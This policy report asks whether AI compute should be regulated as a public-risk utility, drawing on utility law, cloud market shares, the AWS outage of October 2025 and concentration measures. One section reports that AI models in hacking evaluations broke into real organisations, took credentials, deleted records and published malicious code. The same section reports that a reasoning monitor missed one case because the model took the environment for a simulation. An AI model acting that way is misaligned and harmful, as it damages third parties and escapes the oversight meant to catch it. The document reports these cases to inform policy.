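# Should AI compute be regulated as a public-risk utility, and what would that require?

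## What it means to call compute a public-risk utility

Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), installed in data centres. Asad Ramzanali's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes data centres as huge warehouses of servers that draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity and need millions of gallons of cooling water a day. AI developers use compute for research, training new models and inference, which means running a finished model when somebody uses it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. That 1.9 gigawatts would power roughly 1.5 million American homes, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026)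 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

An industry of this size has attracted comparisons with electricity and water. In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026) quotes one by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and notes that commentators in *Jacobin* and *Reuters* have suggested utility regulation. The comparison can mean that customers depend on a few sellers and need protection from them. It can also mean that a data centre's failure, or an attack launched from its machines, can harm people who were never its customers. Utility law has dealt mainly with the first problem. The term "public-risk utility" is meant to describe a business that the law would regulate because of the second.

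### Who owns compute and who uses it

Analysts commonly divide the supply of AI into four layers, as in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) and the law-review article *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. The bottom layer is chips, where the leading firms are Nvidia, which designs them, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines TSMC needs to make them. The second layer is cloud infrastructure, the servers and networks that developers rent. The third is models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude. The top layer is applications, such as chatbots, through which most people encounter a model. Companies can operate in several layers. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its search engine.

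Compute belongs to the second layer, though "cloud" is too narrow a name for it. The term *compute operator* covers both cloud providers, which rent capacity to others, and companies like Meta, which run the same sort of chips in their data centres mostly for their own use.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the big general-purpose clouds. Ramzanali's essay in Issues in Science and Technology gives their market shares in the third quarter of 2025 as 29, 20 and 13 per cent. A year later the shares were 26, 19 and 16 per cent, according to Synergy Research Group data reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their combined share fell only from 62 to 61 per cent, while the market grew by 55 per cent to $168 billion for the quarter. Specialist AI clouds, or "neoclouds", concentrate on renting out AI chips. CoreWeave, one of the largest, has 2 per cent of the market.

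Some AI developers, including Google, Meta and SpaceX, own their data centres. SpaceX acquired the developer xAI in 2026 and has since begun renting capacity to outsiders, including Anthropic and Google. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

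Cloud revenue is a poor guide to who controls AI compute, since it includes much ordinary business computing and excludes machines that companies keep for their own use. Epoch AI instead counts chips, converting each type into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Google is third in the cloud market but first on this measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its holding at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, around a quarter of the world's total. Meta does not appear in the cloud rankings, but Epoch AI estimates that the joint share of AI compute held by five American companies (Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle) rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Anthropic, by contrast, has 2 per cent of the cloud market, according to Synergy, but owns very little hardware.

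Most AI compute does not go into the most advanced models. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five leading developers add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the world's stock, the total is about 20 million. The rest includes compute for the systems that choose posts and advertisements for users of Meta and Google, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists among the significant uses. A law that applied to every owner of AI chips would therefore cover a lot of compute used for advertising.

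### What makes a business a public utility

*Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) defines utilities in a way close to everyday usage, as in effect legal monopolies that operate under government oversight so that an essential service stays reliable and fairly priced. Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, takes a wider view. American law has at one time or another applied public utility principles to railways, telegraphs, banks, grain elevators, slaughterhouses, insurers and even the blacksmiths who shod horses.

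Sitaraman finds some features common to these varied businesses. They supply an input to other activities, as freight haulage does. They sell services rather than goods, and because customers cannot resell a service, the provider gains a kind of power over customers who need it. Competition among these businesses also tends to work badly. One firm or a few may be able to serve the whole market at the lowest cost, the service may become more valuable as more people join it, switching providers may be costly, or the firms may have to connect to one another, as postal services do across borders.

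Sitaraman says lawmakers reasoned by analogy rather than from a checklist, bringing a business under utility law because it resembled those already covered. The history in Werbach's *The Network Utility* (2011) supports this. For centuries the law had required certain businesses, such as ferries and ports, to serve everyone on equal terms. American courts extended this principle to new industries, which they described as "affected with a public interest", in a line of cases on how far the state may control private property. By 1934 the Supreme Court had conceded that the phrase did not define a distinct class of business.

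So whether compute is a utility has no yes-or-no answer. It fits as well as anything on Sitaraman's list as an input to other activities, but the evidence on competition is mixed. A single very large data centre can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, as Nie and colleagues point out, and customers who want to leave a cloud may have to pay "egress fees" to take their data with them. But the cloud market has doubled in eight quarters, market shares have shifted by several percentage points in one year, and SpaceX and Anthropic have just entered Synergy's top ten. Haranas reports that John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many of the newcomers to struggle for profits and some consolidation to follow. Even without a formal index of concentration, the market looks like an oligopoly with real rivalry, which is some way from the monopoly of a utility that owns the only wires to a house.

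Rented compute plainly meets the service criterion, and Nie and colleagues stress how easy it is to meter. When Meta trains a model on its own machines, however, it has no compute customers to overcharge or turn away, so a duty to treat customers fairly would not apply. The economic case for utility regulation is therefore weak for in-house compute, although training a dangerous model in-house makes it no safer.

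Sitaraman groups the traditional goals of utility law as industrial policy (building a network at scale and keeping it reliable), fair commercial practices, and social aims such as universal access and checks on oligarchy. These goals benefit customers, would-be customers and the wider economy that relies on the service, but they do not include protecting strangers from physical harm.

### The computer utility of the 1960s

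Werbach traces the idea of computing as a utility back about sixty years. In the early 1960s only large institutions could afford a computer. Engineers at MIT and elsewhere developed time-sharing, which divided a mainframe's time into slices so short that many users, connected by telephone line, each seemed to have the machine to themselves. Robert Fano, the head of MIT's Project MAC, compared this to an electrical distribution system. In 1966 Douglas Parkhill published a book on the "computer utility", a general-purpose public system that would serve many scattered users at once.

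The economics of computing at the time seemed to favour monopoly. Grosch's law, then an influential rule of thumb, held that a computer's performance rose with the square of its cost. Twice the money would buy four times the power, so the largest installation could always undersell smaller ones. Telephone regulation rested on a similar theory about scale.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversaw American telephone companies, opened an inquiry in 1966, partly because AT&T and Western Union had refused lines to Bunker Ramo, a firm whose new terminals let stockbrokers place trades and exchange messages as well as read prices. Five years later the FCC chose to keep regulating communications but not data processing. Werbach thinks the later success of the information technology industry showed that this choice was wise. Meanwhile, personal computers proved the forecast wrong.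 For roughly two decades most computing was done on separate desktop machines, and by the end of the century computer scientists considered Grosch's law disproved.

Cloud computing brought back shared, remote computers, and Werbach argued in 2011 that it also brought back the old policy questions about connectivity, robustness, the integrity of customers' data and transparency about how the network is run. These are again mostly questions about what the customer gets. The history also gives reason for caution about market structure, because people in the 1960s inferred that computing would be a permanent utility from economies of scale that did not last. AI compute has recently become more concentrated, if Epoch AI's estimates are right, but a legal regime based only on concentration would lose its justification if the trend reversed.

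### Public risk

"Public risk", the other half of the term, comes from a dispute over accident law. In *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law*, a paper for a 1985 engineering symposium, the lawyer Peter Huber distinguished "public" from "private" risks. Public risks are "centrally produced or mass-produced, broadly distributed, often temporally remote" and largely beyond the understanding and control of the people who bear them. Huber's examples include large power stations, jumbo jets, mass-produced vaccines and hazardous waste. Private risks, such as those of driving a car or heating a room with a wood stove, are local and mostly under a person's own control.

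In Huber's account, public risks tend to involve either a minuscule chance of harm to each of very many people, as with pollution, or a very unlikely accident that would harm a great many people at once, as with a nuclear plant. Both kinds can cause the same average harm. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of injury to each of 300 million people produces about 300 injuries a year, and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a single accident that injures all 300 million produces the same number on average. But the first risk generates a steady record of claims that courts and insurers can learn from, while the second will probably generate no claims for centuries and then more than any company could pay.

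Huber drew this distinction to attack American courts, not to justify tougher treatment of public risks. The courts, Huber thought, had moved into an area where juries were incompetent and lawyers were the main beneficiaries. Huber held that newer technologies are generally safer than older ones and public risks generally safer than private ones, so hostile verdicts could drive out a vaccine and leave the disease. Huber therefore wanted expert agencies to judge such technologies and courts to defer to them. Gillette and Krier (1990), in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, keep the distinction but dispute the conclusion, because they think its supporters never showed that agencies would do better. They allow that regulation might be better where an injurer could not pay for all the harm it caused, since the threat of damages then gives it too little reason to take care. That exception matters for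 compute if the damages from its worst accidents would exceed what an operator can pay. The label alone is little guide to how compute should be regulated, because a risk can be public in Huber's sense and also small, or well worth bearing.

The definition needs adjusting to fit compute. In the law-review wording that Gillette and Krier quote, Huber limited public risks to threats to "human health or safety". But a cloud failure that delays wages and card payments for a day may injure nobody and still affect people who had no say in it. Here, public risk therefore also includes the loss of services on which many people depend. This wider definition covers some ordinary commercial failures, so the scale of the loss must matter more in deciding what qualifies.

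Scale matters at the lower end too. Huber conceded that risks lie on a continuum, and Gillette and Krier mention the awkward case of thousands of cars or wood stoves that together pollute the air. A small firm's rented server is closer to a wood stove, while Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic, which Epoch AI estimates held about 700,000 AI chips at the end of 2025, compares better with a power station.

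### The definition and three models for it

In this report, a "public-risk utility" is a business that has utility-style duties because of the public risk it creates, whether or not it has market power. The term is not an established legal category. It borrows from utility law the idea that a private company may owe the public continuing duties, overseen by a regulator, beyond those in its contracts. The reason for imposing these duties comes from Huber's concept of public risk. Market power may justify further duties.

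Political argument tends to conflate utility regulation with safety regulation. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, from July 2025, opens with evidence that AI models may soon help novices create biological threats, and proposes utility regulation. The worry is serious, but price control would do nothing about it, and a right of universal access could make it worse. Addressing it requires safety duties, for which the law already has models outside classic utility regulation.

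| Model | What brings a business under it | What the business must do |
|---|---|---|
| Economic utility (electricity networks) | It supplies an essential service in a market where customers have little or no alternative | Serve everyone in its area on equal terms, charge rates a regulator accepts, keep supply reliable |
| Licensed hazardous facility (nuclear plants) | It wants to build or run a plant whose failure could harm many people, whatever its market share | Obtain a licence first, meet safety and security standards, admit inspectors, plan for emergencies, arrange cover for accidents |
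| Supervised systemic institution (large banks) | It does banking business; stricter rules apply as its size and its links to other institutions grow | Hold capital and liquid assets, undergo continuing examination and stress tests, plan for its own orderly failure |

These models already overlap. A nuclear power station may come under electricity regulation because it sells electricity and under nuclear licensing because it could release radioactive material. Sitaraman counts banking among the historic utility sectors. A legislature could therefore adopt safety duties for compute without price control, or price control without safety duties, and would need to justify each separately. Accident cover is also separable. In the United States, cover for nuclear accidents comes from a dedicated statute, the Price-Anderson Act.

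None of the three models fits compute exactly. The electricity model does not cover a developer that uses only its own machines. Nuclear licensing would, since it is triggered by the plant rather than the customer base. But a reactor's hazard lies in its physical design, while much of a data centre's hazard depends on its tenants' software, which can change overnight without any change to the building. Inspecting the cooling system and the locks would reveal little about that software. Bank supervision is a closer fit here, because a bank's danger also lies largely in its dealings with others, and supervisors examine those dealings year after year. However, bank supervisors can express most of what they find in money, whereas there is no agreed unit for the danger in a tenant's workload.

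Borrowing from more than one model also creates conflicts. An electricity company must connect any customer who meets its terms, but an operator with safety duties would sometimes have to refuse one. Nie and colleagues object to Amazon's 2021 decision to suspend the social network Parler from its cloud, arguing that private companies should not make such choices unilaterally. An operator that found a tenant preparing a cyberattack would face pressure to suspend that tenant unilaterally within minutes. A statute imposing both duties would have to specify which one prevails and whether the operator or a public authority decides.

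## How compute exposes the public to risk

A compute operator can harm third parties in two main ways. Its systems can fail and take down services that its customers provide to others, or someone can use its machines in a way that harms them, deliberately or by accident. Data centres may also raise their neighbours' electricity bills, and the debt that pays for them may unsettle lenders, but those harms come from building and financing the industry. Service failure has the longer record, and one recent case is unusually well documented.

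### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), began to fail in its Northern Virginia region, a group of data centres. The company later published a detailed chronology, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. DynamoDB is a database that customers rent and that many other AWS services rely on. Software finds it by looking up its address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. An automated system keeps those entries current, and AWS runs three independent copies of the part that writes them for safety.

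AWS kept three copies of the automation in case one failed, but that night two of them working at the same time caused a fault. One copy, running unusually late, replaced a new set of addresses with an old one just as a second copy was deleting old sets. The deletion left DynamoDB's entry blank, and from 11:48 pm Pacific time, programs in the region could not open new connections to the database. The automation could not repair the entry, so engineers had to step in. They found the cause in 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 am.

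The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, instead of under three, because AWS's own systems also used DynamoDB. One of them tracks the physical servers behind EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines. It lost contact with those servers while the database was unreachable, then tried to re-register so many at once that the attempts timed out and piled up. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers needed until 5:28 am to clear it. New machines could then start, but a backlog of network settings left some of them unable to communicate. This caused a system that checks equipment health to remove working capacity from service. AWS gives 2:20 pm as the end of the event, though some customers' data warehouses stayed down until early the next morning.

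*AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, reports that the disruption lasted over 15 hours and affected services including Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat. For about an hour and a half, users of AWS's data warehouse worldwide could not run queries with one type of login, because a defect made every AWS region rely on a system in Virginia, where the outage began.

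Some of the people affected had no contract with AWS and probably no idea that it was involved. When they rang businesses that run their call centres on AWS, they heard busy tones, error messages or silence. AWS's customers could at least have prepared for the outage, which the callers could not. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach those copies.

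AWS's account does not estimate the cost of these effects, and a good estimate would be hard to make. It would require knowing how many firms lost service, for how long, and what an hour was worth to each, and it would have to exclude sales that customers postponed until the next day. Multiplying the revenue of every affected company by 15 hours would greatly overstate the loss, since different services failed at different times and much of the cloud kept running. Adding up insurance claims would understate it, because many firms are not insured against a supplier's outage and policies often exclude the first hours. Neither method would count the time lost by people who could not reach a helpline.

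AWS attributed the failure to problems with a directory entry and the software that manages rented servers, not to AI chips. A law that applied to operators based on how many AI chips they own could cover AWS, but on the basis of equipment unrelated to this failure.

### The outages of November 2026

A cluster of failures thirteen months later drew attention to AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, lists them. On 11 November an outage at Microsoft interrupted Outlook, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot around the world. Two days later a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures for more than four hours, the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years. On 16 November a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed customers' transactions, and United Airlines held flights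 because one of its systems failed. On 17 November failures affected Apple, Marriott and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA).

The government and the companies say there is no evidence that these outages are linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. The NSA's outage is indirectly connected to AI, which had helped find flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the outage on the patching of those flaws.

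Most of this list is weak evidence about compute. According to the published explanations, the aviation agency, the bank and the airline had trouble with their own systems, so duties on compute operators would not have helped their passengers and customers. Only Microsoft's failure resembles the AWS case. Both companies traced the fault to what they called a "latent defect" in their own software. Microsoft's was in a network fix that it had begun to deploy in the summer. No one else could have found either defect beforehand. AWS also switched off the faulty automation worldwide after its outage, which suggests that other regions had been running with the same flaw. Apart from the absence of physical injury, this closely fits Huber's description of a public risk.

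### Break-ins during safety tests

The second route, harmful use, has a shorter record. In its best-documented cases, which did not involve criminals, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the systems of real organisations in 2026 while the developers or their contractors were testing how well the models could hack. A common test is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to retrieve secret information from a fictional company's network. Anthropic runs such tests without the safeguards it adds to released models, to measure what the model can do on its own.

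The most serious case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud provider, and a user's account at another service. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had detected and stopped the intrusion but did not yet know whose model was behind it. The company found no tampering with the models it offers to the public, but it had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists.

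OpenAI said on 21 July that it was the source of the breach. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that OpenAI's security team had also noticed the unusual activity. The company had received warnings well before the breach. An internal team saw agents using the internet without permission about a month before 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and on-call staff decided to let the test continue. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, agents began breaking into OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed the company.

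OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three break-ins, the earliest in April. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in September that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic sent notices to all three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed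 the break-ins. In August it found a fourth case, from January.

The testing firm Irregular had supplied the environments for these exercises, and the same fault, an unintended internet connection, also affected Meta and Google. Meta's Muse Spark model entered one company's systems, and *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) relays a report that it made changes there. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. According to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), Irregular says the affected developers learned of the problem in late July, but Google did not publicly confirm its incidents until 18 September. Google says the companies suffered no damage and the model stopped when it recognised them as real, according to *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in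 security test* (Xinhua, 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had similar trouble. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in late July, across 122 attempts at two of its exercises. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The unsanctioned actions failed and, as far as the institute knows, harmed nobody, according to a passage from its report quoted by Willison (2026).

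None of these accounts includes a figure for financial losses. The recorded harm is exposed data, deleted records and the cost of cleaning up, which is small compared with the harm from a day-long cloud failure. The cases matter more as evidence of what the models can do. The models attacked these particular organisations without being told to, and some of the victims had not noticed. A tenant who intended harm and had a similarly capable model without safeguards might do much more damage.

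### What the compute operator could have seen

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so another company may well have been able to cut off the machines. It would have been harder for that company to know that it should. In tests like these, the chips that run the model can be separate from the machines the model operates. In Anthropic's three July cases, the stray internet connection was on the machines the model operated, which can be ordinary servers in someone else's data centre. Anyone monitoring the AI chips would have seen only a model answering requests.

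A company hosting the test machines would have had better clues. In one of Anthropic's runs, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, which an automated abuse check might have flagged. But security firms scan other people's systems for legitimate reasons, and a host cannot tell an authorised scan from an attack without a list of permitted targets. Anthropic's instructions to its models contained no such list. Checking the customers' identities would not have helped either, since they were some of the best-known in the industry.

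OpenAI had an alert and chose to carry on. If OpenAI had been required to pass that alert to its host, the host could have acted on it, so reporting looks more useful here than surveillance by the host. Google and Meta may not have had a separate host. If they ran their models in their own data centres during the tests, each company was both developer and operator. An outside regulator could supervise such a company, but no independent operator would act as a check.

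Anthropic later tested whether its monitoring tools would have caught the break-ins. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught this sort of behaviour reliably. Another set, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Both sets need a detailed view of what the model writes and does. Cloud providers do not normally have that view of a tenant's work, and many tenants would object to giving it to them. The developer is therefore better placed to notice a problem, but the provider can still shut the system down if the developer will not.

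### Is compute the right thing to regulate?

An influential argument for governing AI through its hardware appears in GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, from a research centre on AI policy. It rests on four properties:

- **Detectable.** Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide.
- **Excludable.** A supplier can keep someone from using physical chips, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy.
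- **Quantifiable.** Regulators can count chips and estimate how many calculations they perform.
- **Concentrated in supply.** Very few companies design and make advanced chips or the machines needed to produce them.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), whose recommendations are not the UN's official view, concludes that a system for checking on AI development would need the cooperation of relatively few companies. It also notes that airlines already verify passengers and banks verify customers.

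These properties make compute convenient to regulate, but they don't establish whether it is the source of the danger. People usually link the two because models have tended to become predictably more capable as developers used more compute to train them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore treats training compute as a proxy for capability and as a "regulatory trigger" that identifies models that need closer scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act uses such a threshold, as did a US executive order that is no longer in force.

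Training compute has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 article co-written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, explains why. When the EU drafted its AI Act, 90 to 99 per cent of training compute went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since added later training stages that improve models much more per unit of compute. OpenAI's o1-high, which was probably built on the older GPT-4o, scored 77 per cent on a test of hard science questions, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o. The extra training likely used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, although o1-high also spent longer on each answer.

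The usual count also leaves out relevant work. In distillation, a small model learns by imitating a large one. An early distilled model kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. A rule that counts only the small model's training would leave out the much larger amount of compute used to train the original. A finished model can also do more, without extra training, when a developer connects it to a web browser or coding tools.

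Such rules would bind Google DeepMind's parent company, but that does not affect the technical points, and the article does not recommend abandoning compute metrics. Developers decide roughly how much training compute to use in advance, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the most advanced abilities will probably continue to appear where spending is highest. The objections are also stronger against thresholds for individual models than against duties for facilities. A data centre that trains a large model and then distils a small one from it has done the computation for both, so a regulator looking at the whole site need not decide which model the computation belongs to. This does not resolve the problem when the work is spread across several sites, or when a developer starts from a large model that somebody else trained.

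Another difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute. Epoch AI notes that if better pre-training methods were the only change, policymakers could update the threshold from time to time. But they would have to lower it to keep catching the same level of danger, and each reduction would bring in more, smaller operators. The supply of chips might stay concentrated while the regulated companies went from a few large ones, comparable to power stations, to many small ones, more like Gillette and Krier's thousands of wood stoves.

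Downloadable models weaken excludability more abruptly. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Hugging Face used such a model, GLM-5.2, on its own infrastructure to analyse the July attack, and noted at the time that the unknown attacker might be using one too. Once the weights are public, denying someone the compute to train a comparable model achieves little. Running a large model for many tasks at once still takes substantial hardware, so operators keep some control over heavy users, but they have much less over a patient attacker with a modest number of machines.

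The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise the more basic objection that safety depends on the context in which people use a model, and so is not a property of the model itself. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they argue that the main defences should sit closer to the harm, for instance in email filters. Hugging Face's experience supports their argument. It first tried to study the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim investigating an intrusion from an intruder. In Anthropic's tests, the risk from compute likewise depended on context. The exercises would have been harmless on a sealed network but became attacks on a connected one, and a regulator measuring the quantity of compute could not have detected the difference.

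These objections barely weaken the argument from service failure, because it doesn't depend on training compute as a measure of danger. The operator builds the system that fails and is often the only party able to find the defect, and a regulator can directly investigate how many people depend on that system. The argument supports duties for large cloud providers, covering the control systems their customers share, whether or not AI chips are involved, but it gives little reason to regulate a developer's private training cluster.

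Harmful use is a narrower reason to regulate compute operators. Operators control the machines, so they can help stop a tenant from causing harm, and a very large purchase of compute is a fair reason to ask what the tenant is doing. But the amount of compute is too weak a measure of danger to be the main test, and an operator would usually need someone else to tell it when to act. At OpenAI, that information existed inside the company for weeks before Hugging Face found the intruder on its own servers.

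## Market power and the duties to serve, price fairly and separate businesses

The most developed proposals for regulating the cloud as a utility are motivated mainly by the power Amazon, Microsoft and Google have over their own customers, and only secondarily by outages or misuse. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) includes a draft federal bill. Its competition rules would require equal treatment of customers, public prices and free movement of data, and would force the big companies to split up. They would not cap prices.

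### The complaint against the big three

Ramzanali, who works on technology policy at Vanderbilt University, alleges five market failures, one of which is concentration. Amazon, Microsoft and Google take about two-thirds of cloud revenue, while the three largest American commercial banks hold 35 per cent of their market. Citing the British communications regulator Ofcom, Ramzanali argues that this concentration lets the cloud companies keep profit margins well above a competitive level. But in the same comparison, the three largest American airlines hold 63 per cent of their market and the three largest fixed broadband providers hold 68 per cent of theirs, and no federal regulator sets prices in either industry.

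Vertical integration is the second complaint. The companies rent compute to AI developers, invest in some of them, and sell AI models of their own. By September 2025 Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic and Microsoft nearly $14 billion into OpenAI. The best evidence of harm comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which found that one large provider had moved a startup down the queue for scarce chips to serve a big AI partner.

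Because each cloud belongs to a conglomerate, its owner can also bundle it with unrelated products. Amazon reportedly agreed to carry HBO Max on its Fire TV devices only if the channel's owner, WarnerMedia, extended its AWS contract. Critics also object to private discounts. Large customers get them for promising to spend a certain amount, and new customers often get free credits, so outsiders cannot tell what anyone pays. These discounts are harder to call a market failure, since sellers also offer them when they have to compete.

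The last complaint, high switching costs, has the strongest support. Competition authorities in Britain, France, the Netherlands and South Korea have all described these costs. A customer that leaves a provider may have to retrain staff, rewrite software, reconnect other companies' products and pay egress fees, which are charges for moving data out. Ramzanali accepts that moving data costs something, but the big providers don't charge separately for bringing data in.

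### How concentrated is the market?

Antitrust agencies often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. The US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as "highly concentrated". With their shares of the world cloud market in the third quarter of 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together contribute:

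29² + 20² + 13² = 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410

The smaller firms share the other 38 per cent. If each had 2 per cent, as CoreWeave does, the total would be 1,486. Each would need about 10 per cent for the total to reach the American threshold of 1,800. On this definition, then, the market is below the threshold, and it has been moving further below it. With the shares of a year later (26, 19 and 16 per cent), the big three contribute only 1,293. Squaring gives larger shares more weight, so Amazon's loss of three points lowered the total by more than Google's gain of three raised it.

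A narrower market definition can change the answer. The GW Competition & Innovation Lab notes that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at two layers of the cloud, infrastructure as a service (rented servers, storage and networks) and platform as a service (which adds tools for building and running software). The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* puts the three largest providers' share of infrastructure revenue at about 70 per cent. Three equal firms with that combined share would contribute 1,633 points to the concentration index, and unequal firms would contribute more, so this market could fall on either side of the threshold.

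Geography matters even more. The CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft together had as much as 70 per cent of British customers' cloud spending, according to National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*. However two firms divide a 70 per cent share, they add at least 2,450 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and even a little over 60 per cent would add more than 1,800.

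Counting AI chips instead of cloud revenue does not necessarily raise the concentration score. Epoch AI estimates that Google has about a quarter of the world's AI compute and that five American companies, including Google, have 71 per cent. Those shares imply a score of at least about 1,150, and some of that hardware is not for rent. But a customer that has built everything on one provider's proprietary tools, and cannot afford to rebuild it, faces a single seller, so its score is effectively 10,000, the maximum. The cost of switching is therefore more informative than the worldwide score, and a regulator that wanted to act on market power would do better to start with it.

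### Equal access and equal prices

Under Ramzanali's bill, a cloud provider could not discriminate among "similarly situated users" in access, price or quality of service. This rule, which Ramzanali calls cloud neutrality, would also cover the provider's own businesses, its partners and the companies it has invested in.

Suppose Amazon has 10,000 new chips to rent, and both Anthropic and a smaller rival want them. Amazon would have to publish its policy for allocating scarce capacity and apply it to both. It could not put Anthropic first on the grounds that it has invested in the company. If it did, the rival could sue for three times its losses, and the FTC, the Justice Department or a state attorney general could also sue.

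A lot would depend on the meaning of "similarly situated", which the bill doesn't define. If Anthropic offered to rent the chips for five years and the rival for three months, Amazon could argue that the two are not similarly situated. The duty is also weaker than an electricity company's traditional duty to serve, which generally includes building enough capacity for everyone in its area. The bill doesn't require providers to build capacity, so a provider whose chips are all in use can turn both developers away, provided it treats them alike. Ramzanali would protect only "lawful and reasonable use", which leaves unclear how far a provider could refuse a customer it considered dangerous.

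Neutrality could also apply to the AI models that clouds offer. When Ramzanali wrote, the easiest way to use a leading model in the cloud was through a provider with a financial stake in it. Microsoft's cloud had OpenAI's GPT-5 built in, Amazon's and Google's had Anthropic's Claude, and only Google's had Gemini. Cloud neutrality would give rival developers fair access to chips, but requiring OpenAI to sell its model through Amazon would take a separate AI neutrality rule for developers.

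The bill would require providers to post all their charges and would ban volume discounts and free credits. Suppose a provider rents chips at $2 an hour to one very large tenant, which uses 80 per cent of the hours, and at $3 to everybody else. A single price that brought in the same revenue would be $2.20, so the large tenant would pay 10 per cent more and the small ones about 27 per cent less. That would help new developers, but a total ban goes further than the problem requires. A large, long commitment can lower a provider's costs by guaranteeing use of the machines. The ban would also take credits away from startups, students and publicly funded researchers, as well as from favoured partners.

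Public prices can weaken competition in a market with three large sellers. If each seller can immediately see and match the others' price cuts, none gains much by cutting first. Private deals are unfair to small customers, but they can let a large buyer push one seller to undercut the others. This objection seems serious, and Ramzanali does not address it.

Much of the model comes from American railway law. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned discriminatory practices and required railways to disclose their prices and keep them "reasonable and just". The bill does not require prices to be reasonable or just, so a provider could double its prices and still comply, as long as it posted the new ones and charged everyone the same.

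### Leaving a provider

Competition can restrain prices only if customers can leave, so the bill also requires *portability* and *interoperability*. Portability lets a customer move its data to another provider. Interoperability lets systems at different providers work together continuously. Ramzanali's example is a life science company that keeps its main systems at AWS, analyses its business on Microsoft's cloud, trains models on CoreWeave's cheaper chips and runs the finished models at Google.

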